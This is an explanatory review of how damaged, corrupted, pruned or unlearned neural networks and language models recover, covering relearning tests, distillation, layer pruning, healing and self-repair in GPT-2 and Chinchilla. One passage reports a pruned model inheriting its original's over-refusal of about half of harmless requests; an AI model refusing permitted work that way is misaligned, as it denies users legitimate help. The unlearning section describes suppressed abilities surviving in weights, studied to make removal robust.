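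A damaged network that fails to relearn may have all the parts it needs but have lost plasticity during its original training. Researchers can test this by giving an undamaged copy a new task of similar difficulty. If the copy also learns poorly, the lesion does not fully explain the failure. They can also train a fresh network with the same parts missing. If the fresh network succeeds where the damaged one failed, the surviving structure is sufficient, and the problem lies in the weights from which the damaged network began relearning.

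## Whether relearning rebuilds the old structure or a new one

A damaged network that relearns its task may have rebuilt its old structure or found a different one. Only a different structure is evidence that the old one wasn't essential, because if the network rebuilt the old one, the ability may still depend on it.

Relearning can restore the old structure or produce a new one in the small network that computes 2x by adding two copies of x. If noise lowers one of its output weights from 1 to 0.4, retraining raises both equally, to 0.7 and 1.3. The weights differ from the originals, but the network still adds the outputs of the same two units, so this recovery does not show that it can compute 2x with only one of them. Its recovery after the lesion that deleted one unit does show this. Researchers who say that a network has rebuilt its old structure therefore need to specify whether they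 mean its exact weights, the units involved or the steps of the computation.

### Words that recover without retraining

In *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a Boltzmann machine to link the spellings of 20 short words to randomly chosen meanings. The units in this kind of network switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. They then added noise to the trained weights, which caused many errors, and retrained the network on all but a few of the words. The network also improved on the words they had left out. Plaut's reading network later did the same after damage to its clean-up loop.

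The effect does not depend on this type of network. In *Assignment*, Pearlmutter has students train an ordinary network on two sets of random examples, A and B, add noise to its weights, and retrain it on A alone. Performance on B should also improve if the noise is moderate, the learning rate is not too high, and the retraining is neither too short nor too long.

A network with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁ × a + w₂ × b, where a and b are the inputs. Example A has inputs of 1 and 0 and a target of 3. Example B has inputs of 0.6 and 0.8 and a target of 2.6. The trained network's weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, give the right answer to both. On a graph of w₂ against w₁, the weights that are right for A form one line, those that are right for B form another, and the lines cross at the trained weights.

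Suppose noise raises or lowers each weight by 1. Retraining on A returns w₁ to 3 and leaves the other weight unchanged, because that weight's input is zero. This takes the weights to the nearest point on A's line. The original solution is also on that line, so retraining reduces the weights' distance from it from 1.41 to 1.

| Weights after the noise | Error on B after the noise | Error on B after retraining on A |
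|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 and 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |

The squared error on example B rises in two of the four cases, but its average falls from 1 to 0.64. The size of the fall depends on how much the inputs of A and B overlap. Multiplying the matching inputs and adding the results gives an overlap of c = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. When the squares of each example's inputs add up to 1, as they do here, retraining on A reduces B's average squared error by a fraction c², or 36%.

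A new network gets no such benefit. If both weights start at zero, learning A changes them to 3 and 0, which moves the output for B from 0 to 1.8. This happens to be closer to B's target of 2.6, but if the target had been −2.6, the output would have moved away from it. Averaged over these two targets, the squared error on B rises from 6.76 to 10.

The damaged network improves on B because its weights are the correct ones plus noise, and retraining on A removes some of the noise. Improvement on unpractised examples is good evidence that the old solution was still nearby and that retraining moved the network towards it. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the old solution has gone, because if c is zero, retraining on A does nothing for B, however close the old solution is. Plaut's network did not improve on unpractised words after damage near the letters, although it could relearn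 them.

### The same attention heads return in GPT-2

Hinton and Sejnowski inferred what had happened to the weights from the network's answers. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) directly examined the components of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words.

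The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The right answer is "Rebecca", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible. Some detect that "Mark" appears twice. Others use that information to steer a third group, called name movers, away from "Mark". The name movers then copy "Rebecca" to the output.

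Chhabra and colleagues measured performance as the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. The average difference was 3.55. They then trained the model on sentences that ended with the repeated name, so that Mark gave flowers to Mark instead of Rebecca. After five passes through this data, the difference was −11.06, a strong preference for the wrong name. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the main name movers, now raised the score of "Mark" and lowered that of "Rebecca", and the steering heads had almost no effect.

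A second set of sentences ended with a random name, such as "Stephanie". Training on these stopped the name movers from copying the correct name, mainly because the steering heads now turned them away from both names. In both cases, most of the change was in heads already involved in the task.

After brief retraining on correct sentences, the model recovered, and the same heads performed their original functions again. Head 9 in layer 9 copied the correct name even more strongly than before the corruption. To check that they had found the mechanism, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the outputs of every component outside it with averages. The remaining components alone achieved 95% and 96% of the full model's score in the two recovered models, compared with 87% in the original GPT-2.

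The recovered models also used a few new components, which did the same jobs as the old ones. These additions may be unrelated to the damage, since an uncorrupted copy of GPT-2 trained on the correct sentences also strengthened its existing heads and added new ones. Its score difference rose to 11.56 after three passes. In a second task, completing a date range with a later year, corrupted models again returned to their original mechanism.

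This is strong evidence of regrowth, but nothing prevented the old heads from recovering. The corrupted training was brief and used a low learning rate, so the weights had probably not moved far. Chhabra and colleagues did not test whether the model could relearn the task with these heads switched off. Pruned neurons cannot return, and a language model retrained after pruning can come to represent the lost concepts in other neurons.

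### Digital circuits that settle on new arrangements

A network may also settle on a new arrangement when the old one is still available. In *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) simulated circuits of logic gates joined by fixed wires. Each gate had a table that gave its output for every combination of inputs. In a two-input gate, for example, the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 make it compute AND, and changing them to 0, 1, 1 and 1 makes it compute OR. Repairs could change only these tables.

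The researchers trained a small neural network to make the repairs by updating each gate's table, using only information from that gate and the gates wired to it. They started with a circuit that added binary numbers perfectly and scrambled the tables of 40 gates. The gates could still take any table, so the repair network could have restored the original circuit exactly. Instead, it consistently produced a circuit with different tables that also added perfectly.

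Barylli and colleagues also repaired circuits with ordinary gradient descent, which is not restricted to local information. With each method, they damaged and repaired the circuits up to ten times in a row. They plotted 50,000 working configurations on a map that placed similar ones close together. The repair network's solutions formed several separate groups, while those from gradient descent formed a single group around the original circuit.

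The map reduces 2,560 table entries to two dimensions, so its distances are unreliable. Barylli and colleagues' finding that few repairs led from one group to another is better evidence that the groups are distinct. However, circuits with different tables may still add numbers by the same steps. If two inputs to a gate are always equal, for instance, its table entries for unequal inputs never affect the output. Counting changed entries can therefore exaggerate the difference between circuits, and the researchers did not compare the steps the circuits used.

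Both repair methods began with the same circuit and the same kind of damage, so the choice of method must have influenced the final circuits. Gradient descent works by small corrections, so it favours an old solution that is still close to the damaged network. This may be why GPT-2 returned to its original heads, but a brain may not learn this way.

Gradient descent can also find new arrangements when damage makes the old one impossible. In another experiment, Barylli and colleagues permanently disabled 10% of the gates. The repair network brought accuracy back to about 97%, and gradient descent recovered more of the lost accuracy.

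### Recognising faces without the face units

Researchers can rule out regrowth by keeping the original part switched off throughout retraining. Miao and Dobs (2025) did this in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, using a network that identified 1,714 people from their faces and sorted pictures of objects into 423 categories. Each unit in the network's last convolutional layer responds to one pattern anywhere in the picture. Miao and Dobs defined "face units" as the 20% of these units whose removal most impaired face recognition, and chose "object units" in the same way.

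Removing the face units reduced accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and removing the object units reduced accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. Miao and Dobs then retrained the network under two conditions. In one, they disrupted the units only at the start, so the units could learn again. In the other, they kept the units off throughout retraining.

Retraining on both tasks restored full performance in both conditions, even when the face units and object units were turned off together. The trained network therefore depended on the original units, but another network with the same architecture could perform the tasks without them. Because the original units were off, other parts of the network must have replaced them.

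When the old units could be retrained, the network often reused them. Removing the object units again after retraining did about as much harm as it had in the original network. The network relied on its old face units more after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between the tasks makes the network more likely to reuse specialised units. The same network could therefore recover with or without its old units.

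Miao and Dobs did not identify which units replaced the face units. In the network that had recovered without face units, removing the object units impaired object recognition about as much as before, which they take as a sign that the object units had not taken over face recognition. This test is indirect; measuring face recognition after removing the object units would show whether it now depended on them. The replacements could be new face units in the same layer, or face recognition could be spread across many units. The new units might even perform the same computation as the old ones in a different place.

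Some neurons are harder to replace than others. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that two image-recognition networks fell to about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing on a test with ten categories, after losing the 10% of neurons with the highest weights. Twenty rounds of retraining did not raise their accuracy. After losing other groups of neurons, the networks recovered and sometimes exceeded their original accuracy. The lasting damage came mainly from losing neurons in a narrow band around the top 0.1% by weight.

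The remaining 90% of neurons were probably enough to learn something about the pictures, so the lesion may have blocked the signal's path through the network or left it with weights from which training could not progress. Training a new network with the same neurons missing would help distinguish these explanations.

### What distillation leaves behind

A network can also keep much of its old structure when its answers show no sign of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with "unlearning", training intended to remove an ability from a model. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on the four operations of arithmetic. They then used several methods to suppress Korean in the first, and multiplication and division in the second. The table gives the results for one method, which trained the models to treat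 every possible next word as equally likely on the unwanted material.

| | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in multiplication and division | 86.75% | 1.25% |
| Accuracy in addition and subtraction | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Prediction error on Korean text | 3.47 | 12.38 |
| Prediction error on English text | 4.94 | 4.99 |

By these scores, the models had almost lost the unwanted abilities, but they quickly regained them in a relearning test of 500 training steps. The test used about 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. The Korean model had originally learned from about a billion Korean tokens.

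Lee and colleagues also used distillation, training new networks from random weights to copy the suppressed models' outputs. The new networks behaved much like the suppressed models but relearned the missing abilities much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never been trained on Korean or multiplication. The suppressed models' advantage must therefore have come largely from structure in their weights that did not show in their outputs.

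Lee and colleagues trained a model that knew Korean to match the outputs of one that had never learned it. They also trained a network that started with random weights to match the same outputs. Both matched them almost perfectly, but the model that had once known Korean then learned it much faster than the other network. The same happened with multiplication and division. They conclude that training can change a model's behaviour drastically while leaving the underlying abilities intact.

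They also varied how much of the old weights they erased. They shrank a suppressed model's weights by a chosen proportion, added a little noise and then trained the model to copy the outputs it gave before this change. The more they erased, the more slowly the model relearned Korean. In arithmetic, resistance to relearning increased most clearly when they shrank the weights by at least 55%. This is what we would expect if the speed of relearning depends on how much of the old structure survives.

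The final score in a relearning test can be misleading. A blog post also called *Distillation robustifies unlearning* reports that even the model that had never learned multiplication and division reached about 50%. A suppressed model would therefore have shown signs of surviving knowledge if it reached 50% much sooner than that model, but not if it only matched its final score.

A distilled network can also be an unreliable baseline, because the outputs it copies can carry information about the suppressed ability. One method left a model with 6.75% accuracy in multiplication and division, and the network distilled from that model relearned faster than those distilled from better-suppressed models. In the blog post, the team suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, but the network they distilled from it still relearned the ability easily. A model that never learned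 the ability is therefore a safer comparison.

Fast relearning shows that something useful survived, but it doesn't show that the network uses its old components again. Testing that requires comparing the components directly, as Chhabra and colleagues did in GPT-2. Lee and colleagues did not trace which units the models used for Korean before the disruption and after relearning.

### A checklist for telling regrowth from replacement

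With saved copies of a network from before the damage, after it and after retraining, researchers can carry out the following checks.

| Check | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Keep the original part switched off throughout retraining. | Full recovery means that other parts can replace it. Failure may only mean that retraining was too short or got stuck. |
| Let the original part relearn, then remove it again. | A large drop means that the network has come to rely on it again. Little or no drop suggests that other parts now do the work or can stand in for it. |
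| Retrain on some examples and test others whose answers are unrelated. | Improvement on the others suggests a return towards the old solution. No improvement leaves the question open. |
| Compare relearning with a new network that has the same parts missing and gets the same retraining. | Faster relearning in the damaged network suggests that useful structure survived, but does not show which units use it. |
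| Retrain only the output layer. | Full recovery suggests that the earlier layers still hold the necessary information. Failure, as in the network that lost its cerebellum-like pathway, means that they do not hold it in a form the output layer can use. |
| Compare what each component does before the damage and after recovery. | The same jobs in the same components indicate regrowth. The same jobs elsewhere indicate relocation, and different steps indicate a new method. |
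| Give an undamaged copy the same retraining. | Changes that also appear in the copy are probably effects of the training, not of recovery. |
| Repeat the experiment with other lesions, starting weights and learning rules. | If the outcome varies, a single recovery does not show what the architecture generally does. |

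## Removing neurons and layers from language models, then retraining them

Engineers prune language models to make them cheaper to run and usually retrain them afterwards, so pruning provides a lot of evidence about recovery from permanent damage. Unlike the corrupted GPT-2, which regained its old components when Chhabra and colleagues retrained it, a pruned model can recover only by using the components that remain.

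### Do particular weights matter?

The simplest way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights, but a small weight can matter more than a large one. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla instead estimated how much the network's error would rise if they deleted each weight. In a fully trained network, a tiny change to one weight hardly affects the error. The damage from a larger change depends on how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight moves away from its trained value. For a weight w with curvature h, the estimated rise is

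½ × h × w²

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 gives 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 gives 0.5, so the larger weight is the better one to delete. The formula treats each weight separately, so it can miss that two weights can stand in for each other. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* that Hassibi and Stork soon improved the method by accounting for such interactions.

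In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial random values. The smaller network then learned about as well as the full one, so it didn't need the trained values. It did worse when they gave the remaining weights new random values, which suggests that the initial values mattered.

Zhuang Liu and colleagues cast doubt even on that in the same year, as *Small LLMs* recounts. They removed whole groups of units from image-recognition networks and retrained what was left. New networks of the same reduced design, trained from random weights, did as well or better. Pruning had found a good design, but keeping the surviving weights gave no lasting benefit. However, when they deleted scattered individual weights from larger networks, the networks trained from random weights did not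 quite match the pruned ones.

*Small LLMs* makes the same comparison with language models. The pruned models were trained on 200 billion tokens, then half their weights were removed and they were trained on another 50 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests, where guessing would score about 34%.

| Parts removed | Fresh network, 50 billion tokens | Pruned network, 50 billion tokens after the cut | Fresh network, 250 billion tokens |
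|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Scattered weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

The networks in the first two columns had the same training after the cut. The pruned networks did better, so their surviving weights were still useful. This advantage shrank as more of the model was removed, and it had almost disappeared when only about a fifth was left.

### Half the neurons of DistilBERT

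In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where in a model a lost ability reappears. They trained three small language models from 2019 to find the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

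They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the real names that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After pruning, DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, with a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147. Retraining raised the F1 score to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

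After retraining, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names had fallen from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, had risen from 14% to 20%. Some of the replacement neurons had already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" too. Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship between a neuron's earlier and later responses is loose. Their measure ranks neurons against one another, so it shows where the response to place names is strongest but not how much of it has returned.

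Lo and colleagues do not state whether they kept the deleted weights at zero during retraining. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, ordinary training leaves them at zero, because the correction to an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output and the correction to an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight. If only the incoming weights are zero, the neuron can learn again. Diagrams of the retrained DistilBERT show the deleted neurons as inactive, which suggests that other neurons took over. Miao and Dobs kept the original units in their face-recognition network off throughout retraining, so any recovery had to come from other units.

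Lo and colleagues also deleted a random half of the neurons in another of the models, DistilGPT2, to check whether the choice of neurons mattered. The table shows that model's F1 scores.

| Neurons removed | Before | After the cut | After two passes | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most responsive to place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

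Lo and colleagues argue that the quicker recovery in the first row is specific to losing neurons that represent a concept. A simpler explanation is that these neurons mattered less to the task than a randomly chosen half did, so the model had less to recover. The DistilBERT experiment had no comparison with random removal, so the model's collapse may have come from losing so many neurons rather than from losing the ones for place names.

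Both versions of DistilGPT2 also ended with higher scores than the original. The original had probably not finished learning the task, in which case the same extra training would have improved an undamaged copy too.

### Does it matter which layers go?

Removing a whole layer from a language model sounds more drastic than removing neurons, but it does not cut the signal's path. Each layer adds an adjustment to the numbers it receives:

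output = input + adjustment

When a layer is removed, its input passes straight to the next layer. If the removed layer made only a small adjustment, the next layer receives almost the same input as before. Engineers therefore often remove the layers that change their input least.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that removing a layer that barely changes its input can greatly reduce accuracy, because later layers can amplify that small change. Layer 16 of the OLMo model hardly changes its input, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

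They compared three ways of choosing which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B. The first took out the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least, then tested the remaining layers again before taking out another. The second removed the layers that changed their input least, and the third chose layers at random. They then retrained each model on the training questions for eight multiple-choice tests. In the table, a score of 0 is what guessing would get and 100 is perfect.

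| Layers removed | Least effect on accuracy | Least change to input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | About 45 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

After healing, random removal of 25% of the layers was competitive on some tests but not on average. Hinostroza and colleagues, who describe it as competitive, give no average for it on this scale, but applying their formula to their scores on the separate tests gives about 45, well below the two careful methods. Healing made those two methods almost equal at 25%. At 50% the choice of layers mattered a great deal, and at 75% every model did badly.

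Removing a random 25% of the model's layers left its average accuracy at 37.5%, close to the 34% expected from guessing. Healing still raised it to 62.7%.

The results were very different on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. The intact model scored 65.1%. With half the layers removed, chosen by their effect on accuracy, the model scored 55.6% before healing and 55.5% after it. With the other two methods, it scored about 26% even after healing. Healing did not restore the lost knowledge, probably because the training questions covered too few of the facts in the test.

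A layer may seem redundant by one test but not by another. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two tests of whether layers are interchangeable. One replaces a layer with a copy of another, and the other swaps two layers. Garcia used each test to choose up to three layers to remove from the language model Qwen3-8B, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the layers chosen by the swap test raised perplexity by 2.5% to 10%, while removing those chosen by the replacement test raised it by 11% to 48%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked equally well.

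Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important, and the remaining layers may partly compensate for the loss before any retraining.

Some models have many parts that a given task hardly uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, removed the experts that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used least when translating. Removing half the experts, without retraining, lowered translation quality only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale where 1 is best. Removing experts at random lowered it substantially more. Translation barely needed the least-used experts, so the small drop is not evidence that the model recovered. Removing 69% of the experts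 lowered the score to 0.859, and a short period of retraining raised it to 0.904.

### What healing restores and what it leaves behind

An average across tests can hide the loss of one ability. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four small language models and tested six abilities separately. Mathematics, measured on GSM8K, and function calling almost disappeared in every model. In function calling, a model uses another program by giving the right function name and details in the right format. The table shows retention, which is the score as a share of the intact model's score.

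| | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling after the cut | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Function calling, healed on 1 million tokens | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Function calling, healed on 4.48 million tokens | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics after the cut | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Mathematics, healed on 1 million tokens | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
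| Mathematics, healed on 4.48 million tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Function calling and mathematics were damaged about equally, but only function calling mostly recovered. A score of zero is therefore a poor predictor of how well an ability will recover. Plaut likewise found that his reading network recovered differently from lesions at two sites, even though the lesions caused similar damage.

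Function-calling scores probably fell partly because the models made formatting errors. After the cut, only 6% of Llama's function calls, and none of Qwen's, were in a format that a program could read. A model that picks the right function still scores zero if it leaves out a bracket. Relearning a format may be easier than relearning how to solve a problem.

Salim and colleagues found a similar weakness when they removed attention heads and other units from within the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's ability to follow instructions failed first. Removing 30% of the model lowered its score for following instructions from 0.74 to 0.41, whereas its knowledge and reasoning scores were still more than half their original values with 50% removed. They suggest that much of the apparent loss on other tests was a failure to answer in the expected form. Retraining on general instructions improved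 maths scores slightly more than retraining on maths problems did, but all these gains were small, averaging 0.01 or less across tests.

The form of the answers cannot explain the whole loss in mathematics, because accuracy also fell on short sums with single-digit answers. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, average accuracy on these sums across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29%. Retraining raised it to 51.1%.

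Arithmetic errors compound in word problems that take several steps. If a problem takes five calculations, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will solve about 77% of such problems (0.95⁵), while one that gets each right 75% of the time will solve about 24%. Mathematics can therefore lag behind other abilities even if retraining restores much of the skill needed for each step.

Models also differed in how much they recovered. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K's practice problems. Llama regained about 65% of its original score. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, or 73% of its original score, while Mistral reached only 11.3%, a quarter of its original 46.1%.

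Far more training did not solve the problem in Minitron, the one heavily retrained model that Shrestha and colleagues examined. Minitron is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, which Shrestha and colleagues report as 49.2% of the original model's score. It kept 34.3% of the original's score on a programming test and remained poor at simple arithmetic.

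Minitron lost twice the share of its layers that the other models did, so we cannot tell from its results how much the extra training helped. Its developers also report better results after further training on mathematics and code. Shrestha and colleagues treat the Minitron result as suggestive only.

Incomplete recovery can also mean that researchers stopped retraining too soon. Dhoka and colleagues used short trials of up to 300,000 tokens to predict how far mathematics would recover. They predicted limits of 0.10 for Qwen and 0.04 for SmolLM2, but with longer training the models reached 0.29 and 0.34. They also predicted that Llama would recover fully by 4.48 million tokens, but it reached only 0.58. The short trials could not distinguish an ability that was returning slowly from one that had stopped improving.

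Recovery also depended on which weights were trained. Dhoka and colleagues usually trained small sets of extra weights attached to every layer. When they retrained only the last three layers on the same data, average retention was about the same in Llama but 0.05 to 0.18 lower in the other three models. A network may therefore fail to recover because its training leaves the necessary weights fixed, as happened when Voce and colleagues retrained only an output layer.

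### Healing the intact model too

Healing, the extra training a model gets after pruning, can also improve an intact model. Researchers can therefore tell whether a pruned model has fully recovered only by giving the intact model the same training and comparing the two. Suppose an intact model scores 60% on a test and a pruned copy scores 65% after healing. If the same training would raise the intact model's score to 75%, the copy still scores 10 points lower because of its missing layers.

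Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of Llama-3-8B's layers, choosing them by their effect on accuracy. After retraining, the pruned model averaged 73.2%, compared with 70.0% for the original, but only the pruned model had trained on questions from each test. They also reported each model's best result from ten passes through the training data, which they selected using the test questions. This selection raises the scores somewhat, but it applies to all three methods of choosing layers.

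Dhoka and colleagues did not heal their intact models either. After one kind of healing, the pruned Llama produced correctly structured data twice as often as the original, a retention of 2.02. The original had been bad at this, and healing taught the pruned model to do it. When they calculated averages, they counted any retention above 1 as 1, which stops such gains from hiding losses elsewhere but does not correct scores below 1. If the same training would also have improved the intact model's mathematics, the true retention in mathematics is lower than the figure in the table.

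A fair comparison must also count all the training each method uses. Dhoka and colleagues tested a method that used 21 short trials to decide how to divide a million healing tokens among the six abilities. In two of the four models, it improved mathematics more than dividing the tokens equally did. But the trials used another 3.48 million tokens. When the researchers spent those tokens on more healing, divided equally, the results were as good or better in every model.

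Scores also need adjusting for guessing. Dhoka and colleagues calculate

corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

On a knowledge test with four options per question, the intact Qwen scored 0.58 and the pruned one about 0.33. Ordinary retention, the pruned score divided by the intact score, is 0.33 / 0.58, or 0.57. Corrected retention first subtracts the 0.25 expected from guessing, which gives (0.33 − 0.25) / (0.58 − 0.25), or 0.24. Llama's ordinary retention was 0.76, but its corrected retention was −0.05, meaning the pruned model did no better than guessing. The correction is unreliable when the intact model also scores close to guessing, as Llama did at 0.32.

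Even with these controls, a result may not apply beyond the test. Dhoka and colleagues took the mathematics problems they used for healing from GSM8K's training set, so the models practised the same kind of problem they were later tested on. The models might recover less on other kinds of mathematics.

### Relearning from data or copying the intact model

In most of these recoveries, the pruned model learned to copy the intact one. Shrestha and colleagues, Dhoka and colleagues, and Martin and colleagues all retrained pruned models on answers generated by the intact versions. Minitron also learned from its unpruned original. This is still relearning, because the training changed the models' weights, but the intact model supplied examples of the lost function. Stroke patients can learn from a therapist, but they have no intact copy of their own brain to learn from.

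A pruned model can recover much more of its performance when it is retrained on the intact model's answers. Shrestha and colleagues retrained a pruned Llama on a general instruction dataset, using either the answers that came with the dataset or new ones from the intact Llama. With Llama's own answers, the pruned model retained 91.4% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, 25.9 percentage points more than with the supplied answers. The intact model's answers may have been better, and they may also have been easier to learn because they were close to what the remaining layers already tended to produce.

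Models can recover without this help. Lo and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on human-labelled news reports, and Hinostroza and colleagues used the questions and answers that came with each test. Salim and colleagues did use a teacher, but it was a larger model from a different family. Their small gains don't show that such a teacher is worse, because the studies also differed in which parts they removed and how much they retrained the models.

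A healed model can also relearn the original model's faults. The intact Qwen that Dhoka and colleagues used refused 97% of unsafe requests, but also 51% of harmless ones. After healing on answers that included the intact model's refusals, the pruned model refused 59% of harmless requests. When the healing data contained no examples about safety, the pruned model refused only 6% of harmless requests, but also only 50% of unsafe ones. The pruned model regained the intact model's excessive caution only when the healing data included examples of refusals.

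Measuring how much a model kept from before the damage again requires a comparison with a fresh network. A million tokens would teach a fresh network very little, so the models that Dhoka and colleagues healed must have relied heavily on what survived. After tens of billions of tokens, the surviving weights matter much less. In *Small LLMs*, the fresh network trained on 50 billion tokens scored almost 90% as far above guessing as the layer-pruned network did. The pruned network could therefore have learned most of the ability it showed on those tests from the new data alone.

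## How language models compensate without retraining

When part of a language model is pruned, later parts can change their outputs and make up for some of the loss. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without any change to the model's weights. Regaining the rest usually requires further training, called healing.

### A running sum

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer adds its adjustment to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely.

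Because the contributions add up, researchers can calculate how much each component directly raises or lowers a token's score. Removing a component takes away this direct effect and changes the total that later components receive, so their contributions may change too.

Suppose an early component adds 2 to the score of the right answer. The effect of removing it depends on what a later component does.

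| Later component | Score before removal | Score after removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the early component | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Subtracts 70% of what the early component added | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Adds 1.4 only if the early component is missing | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

In the last two rows, the score drops by 1.4 less than the early component contributed, and researchers count this difference as self-repair. In the second row, the difference arises because removing the early component ends the opposition to it, while in the third row a backup takes over. Researchers cannot tell from the size of the drop which of these has happened.

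### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small names the person who receives a gift, a task that Chhabra and colleagues later used to study relearning. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers, the attention heads that copy the recipient's name, with averages from sentences containing unrelated names, which removed the information about who the recipient was. The model's score for the recipient's name minus its score for the giver's name fell by only 5%.

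They then identified the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer and named them "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the repeated name.

Dropout might encourage compensation, but compensation can occur without it. This training method switches off random parts of a network, which favors networks that still work without any one part. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible for the compensation, but McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of the Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights, trained without dropout.

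"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" tested Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". In one example, ablating all the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

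Each layer also contains a block of ordinary neurons, called an MLP. Several of the later MLPs had been lowering the score of the model's top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention heads and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost score. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLPs lowering the score less. The name "Hydra effect" is therefore misleading for much of what they measured, because other attention heads didn't have to take over.

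### Partial, noisy and partly a matter of division

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers of heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models while the models processed ordinary text. They measured self-repair as in the table above. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

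Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model compensated so much that it predicted the right token better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from normalisation, a step in which the model divides the final total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution becomes larger. For example, if the right token has a score of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. If normalisation then makes the remaining contributions 2% larger, the score is 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has changed its output.

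Rushing and Nanda confirmed this in the last layer of a small model, where only normalisation could respond to the loss of a head. Across many layers and models, they roughly estimated that normalisation restored 30% of a head's direct effect. Setting a head's output to zero shrank the total more reliably than replacing it with the head's output on other text, so the choice of ablation affects how much self-repair researchers find.

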